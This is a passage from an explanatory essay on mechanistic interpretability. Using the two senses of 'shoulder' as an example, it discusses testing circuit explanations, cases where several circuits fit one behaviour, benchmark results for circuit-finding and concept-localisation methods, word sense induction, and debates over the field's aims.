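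The most awkward case is "She gave him the cold shoulder, which is part of the", because the circuit gives no clear prediction for it. "Cold" could describe a body part, and nothing in the circuit represents an idiom. Supporters of the explanation could account for an active body feature by saying that the model still represents the literal meaning, or for an inactive one by saying that the model recognises the idiom. Since the explanation would fit either result, neither would support it unless they had predicted that result beforehand.

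The blame sentence tests whether a feature is specific. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the same problem with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on mentions of the bridge, but it could have been detecting bridges or famous landmarks in general. Anthropic's researchers therefore checked that it was strongest only for this bridge, and that amplifying it changed what the model wrote. The amplified model brought up the bridge even when asked about the food at McDonald's.

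A prediction is most useful when rival explanations would lead us to expect different results. If the model produces "road" after "hard shoulder", that counts against a pure shortcut, because "hard" alone has little to do with roads. This result doesn't distinguish a model that settles the sense at "shoulder" from one that combines the two words at the end, but the activity of the roadside feature might. Predicting unexpected errors is useful for the same reason. For example, Gao and colleagues predicted that their model would close long lists with too few brackets.

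### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. One function was XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. In a single XOR network, they found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, each with about 536 possible interpretations, for a total of roughly 45,000 explanations.

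Some of this ambiguity arises because different methods can compute the same function. A program can compute XOR, for example, as "one or the other, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, so the outputs can't show which one the program uses. Researchers have to look at the intermediate steps, but Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could match the network's internal activity too.

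With "shoulder", part of the ambiguity would come from testing too few sentences. "Body unless the clue is gravel" and "road unless the clue is painful" both fit the original pair, but they give different answers for "the new shoulder". *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes this problem, called underspecification, from overdetermination, in which a model really has several mechanisms that are each sufficient. Heads A and B are an example of overdetermination, because A alone and B alone tie if the only criterion is the smallest faithful circuit. More sentences, or a narrower class of allowed explanations, can reduce underspecification. Overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions, such as removing A and B together.

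The problem also occurs in language models, which are far larger than a network for XOR. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families, using questions in ordinary language, and found that more than one group could be sufficient. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so the pain sentence may have fewer alternative circuits than "cold shoulder".

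Circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups of tokens recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect differences, as they did in small models that used separate components for two rules.

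If a circuit for "painful" and "bruised" looks different from one for "gravel" and "paved", researchers should test each circuit on the other's sentences before concluding that the model treats bodies and roads separately.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) analysed GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task using 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the ablation method and the measure of success. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. He then turned each circuit into a short standard statement of where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. About 48% of the statements placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones.

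Much of that contradiction comes from circuit size. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections never disagreed with others of the same size, and judging by the published counts, most of them got the "early" label. Random circuits that large also all get the same label, because they touch every component. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, against 38.2% for random circuits. Standardising only the measure of success left the disagreement rate for the full statements at 59.4%.

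Mahale also found that his circuits, unlike those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, were not interchangeable in function. The two studies used different tasks, but the more likely reason is that Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the input and kept the method fixed, whereas Mahale changed what the method was used to find. A set of connections that is sufficient for an answer can easily differ from a set whose removal destroys that answer, as heads A and B show.

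### Does it matter if there are several?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may only need to predict a model's behaviour and let people change it. Williams and colleagues go further and question the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and intervene on the network, and they expect different purposes to need different levels of detail. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise argues that someone making a crude change to a model can accept a coarser explanation than someone trying to guarantee its performance.

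Anyone who only wants to turn "road" into "body" can use head A's circuit or a circuit with both heads, as long as the change works. But finding a circuit that works isn't enough for a guarantee. If an engineer disables head A to stop a model from using some clue, and head B carries the same clue, the model will go on using it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this as a common gap between claims and evidence, in which researchers find one circuit that produces the behaviour and then describe it as if it were the only one.

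As a precaution, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search with different settings and reporting the connections found in most runs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't require choosing a circuit. It estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is, which could help show whether a readable small model handles "shoulder" in the same way as a large one.

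### Tests with known answers

If researchers know a model's circuit in advance, they can check whether a method finds it. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve the John and Mary task with a circuit they had chosen. They measured how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others (AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it. One of their scores, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better.

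| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 Small, circuit-model distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, with activations from a matched sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, with gradients taken at several inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| The same, with gradients taken at several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

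Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once, which takes far less compute than running each patch separately. Taking the gradients at several points makes the estimates more accurate, and the version with several inputs did best on average across the benchmark.

The two columns rank the methods very differently. Exact patching had the best distance in GPT-2 but did worse than chance at finding the planted circuit, possibly because it runs so slowly that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. Attribution patching with averages showed the opposite pattern. So a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour well is weak evidence that the method has found the right connections.

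The distance is also a poor measure of how well a method finds circuits small enough to read. It gives each percentage point of circuit size equal weight, so circuits with up to 1% of the connections account for only about 1% of the range. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count, so a method could fail completely at every size below about 300 connections and still score around 0.01. Those small sizes are the ones that matter for "shoulder", because nobody can follow an explanation with thousands of steps.

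A follow-up competition brought small improvements. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that the best entries either combined several methods or discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. These entries reached distances of 0.02 to 0.03 in GPT-2, about the same as before, and no entry was best on every measure.

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find one particular concept in a vector. For a city such as Paris, for example, changing the part that represents the country should change the answer about the country and leave the continent alone. A version for "shoulder" would change the sense without changing whether the word is a noun. These are average accuracies across layers in Llama-3.1 8B, in per cent:

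| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected coordinates of the vector | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| New method with a simple nonlinear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |

Distributed alignment search trains a set of directions so that swapping them has the effect the researchers' hypothesis predicts. It did better than SAE features, which were no better than the vector's ordinary coordinates. But the comparison favours distributed alignment search, because SAEs learn their features without using the hypothesis.

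The newest scores call for more caution. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible nonlinear methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. Like a large probe, such a method could pass a test for the sense of "shoulder" by working it out from the word "painful", even if the model doesn't.

No task in the benchmark requires a model to choose between two senses of a word. Such a test could be made by building a circuit into a small model trained on invented homonyms like "structalade", because both the senses and the mechanism would then be known.

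### Are there really two senses?

The analysis so far has assumed that "shoulder" has two senses, one for the body and one for the road. Dictionaries differ in how finely they divide words, and a lexicographer could count the joint, the area around it, a cut of meat and part of a jacket as one sense or four. If the model divides the word differently, a search for exactly two senses could find two and still misdescribe the model.

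One possible way to avoid the problem is to let a program discover the senses. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2025), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested this on nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor. Earlier tests had used mostly ambiguous words, but theirs kept the natural mixture, which includes many words with a single sense. A program sorted the sentences for each word into groups, which they compared with SemCor's labels.

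| Method | Score on the test set |
|---|---|
| BERT vectors, with help from Wiktionary | 76.0 |
| All sentences for a word in one group | 74.4 |
| BERT vectors, with extra unlabelled sentences | 74.0 |
| PolyLM, the best earlier system | 72.7 |

No method without a dictionary beat the baseline of assuming that every word has one sense. Language models asked to sort the sentences did worse. On the development set, GPT-4o scored 66.9 and Llama 3.3 70B 64.2, against 73.6 for putting all of a word's sentences in one group. The Llama models tended to lose track of the task after about 300 sentences. Newer models may well do better.

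The scoring method makes the trivial answer hard to beat. For each sentence, precision is the share of its group that has the same sense, and recall is the share of all sentences with that sense that are in its group. The score combines the averages of the two in the same way as F1. Suppose there are 50 sentences with "shoulder", of which 25 are about injuries, 24 about people standing shoulder to shoulder and one about a road. The scores of two possible answers depend on the dictionary:

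| Answer | Dictionary with two senses, body and road | Dictionary with three senses |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 98 | 65 |
| Three groups | 68 | 100 |

With the two-sense dictionary, a program that never separates out the road sense scores 98, while one that does but also splits the body sense scores 68. Mosolova and colleagues chose this measure because it handles several kinds of error better than the alternatives. On another measure, which tends to favour splitting, PolyLM scored 33.6, compared with 28.1 for putting every use in a single group. It is still fair to call the problem "unsolved", since the best method needed Wiktionary and gained less than two points.

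A more direct way to choose the categories for a language model is to copy the vector from "pork shoulder" into the pain sentence and check the later predictions. If none of them change, the model treats the two as one sense for that purpose. If "pig" becomes more likely and "body" less likely, the model distinguishes them, even if a dictionary doesn't. The result could vary with the rest of the sentence, so the number of senses may depend on what the model has to predict.

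### What should the field aim for?

Some recent results are encouraging for researchers who want to reverse-engineer whole models. Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on sparse models, argued in late 2025 that full understanding remains a worthwhile goal. His best evidence is that a person can check nearly everything that affects the sparse model's circuit for quotation marks. The boldest claim about ordinary models is Nick Cammarata's, that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function.

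In 2025, by contrast, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind turned to partial methods that prove useful on practical tasks, even if these leave most of the model unexplained. Their strongest evidence is that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAEs did. But a tool can succeed on the practice task for the wrong reason. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that such a success supports a broader claim only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same test but fail in real use. For example, a probe that finds shoulder injuries in hospital notes may have learned only to recognise the medical topic, and would then fail on reports of roadside accidents.

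Others think the programme is misguided. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models are complex systems, and that nobody should expect to reduce them to mechanisms a person can follow. They pointed to years of work with few practical results and to DeepMind's retreat from SAEs, and recommended studying high-level representations instead. Their argument is stronger against a complete account of a model than against an account of one distinction, which might involve few enough parts to follow. Beckmann and Queloz take a middle position. They see real evidence of understanding in the features and circuits found so far, but stress that models often use parallel mechanisms unlike those one would expect in a person.

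Nobody has a single figure for how much of a model's behaviour researchers have explained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition covers a whole small model, but it predicts text only as well as that model did after 12% of its training. Cammarata's 90% refers to individual neurons, so the share of predictions explained could be much lower. If a prediction depends on a chain of ten neurons, and each independently has a 90% chance of being described correctly, the chance that all ten descriptions are correct is only about 35%.

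Programs now search for circuits and measure their faithfulness, and language models write most descriptions of features, but checking those descriptions is harder to automate well. If 49 out of 50 ordinary uses of "shoulder" refer to the body, a feature that responds to the word in any sense could get the label "body part", and a second AI system that tested the label on ordinary text would find it right 98% of the time. To find the mistake, the second system would have to seek out sentences about road shoulders and pork shoulders. Current models can easily write such sentences, but someone has to ask for them or build a system that searches for counterexamples by itself.

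AI judges also add variation of their own. Mahale used fixed rules instead of a language model to turn circuits into statements, because with a language model he could not have told disagreements between circuits from inconsistency in the descriptions. An automated checker for "shoulder" should therefore describe the same circuit several times and record its predictions for the new sentences before anyone runs those sentences through the model under study.
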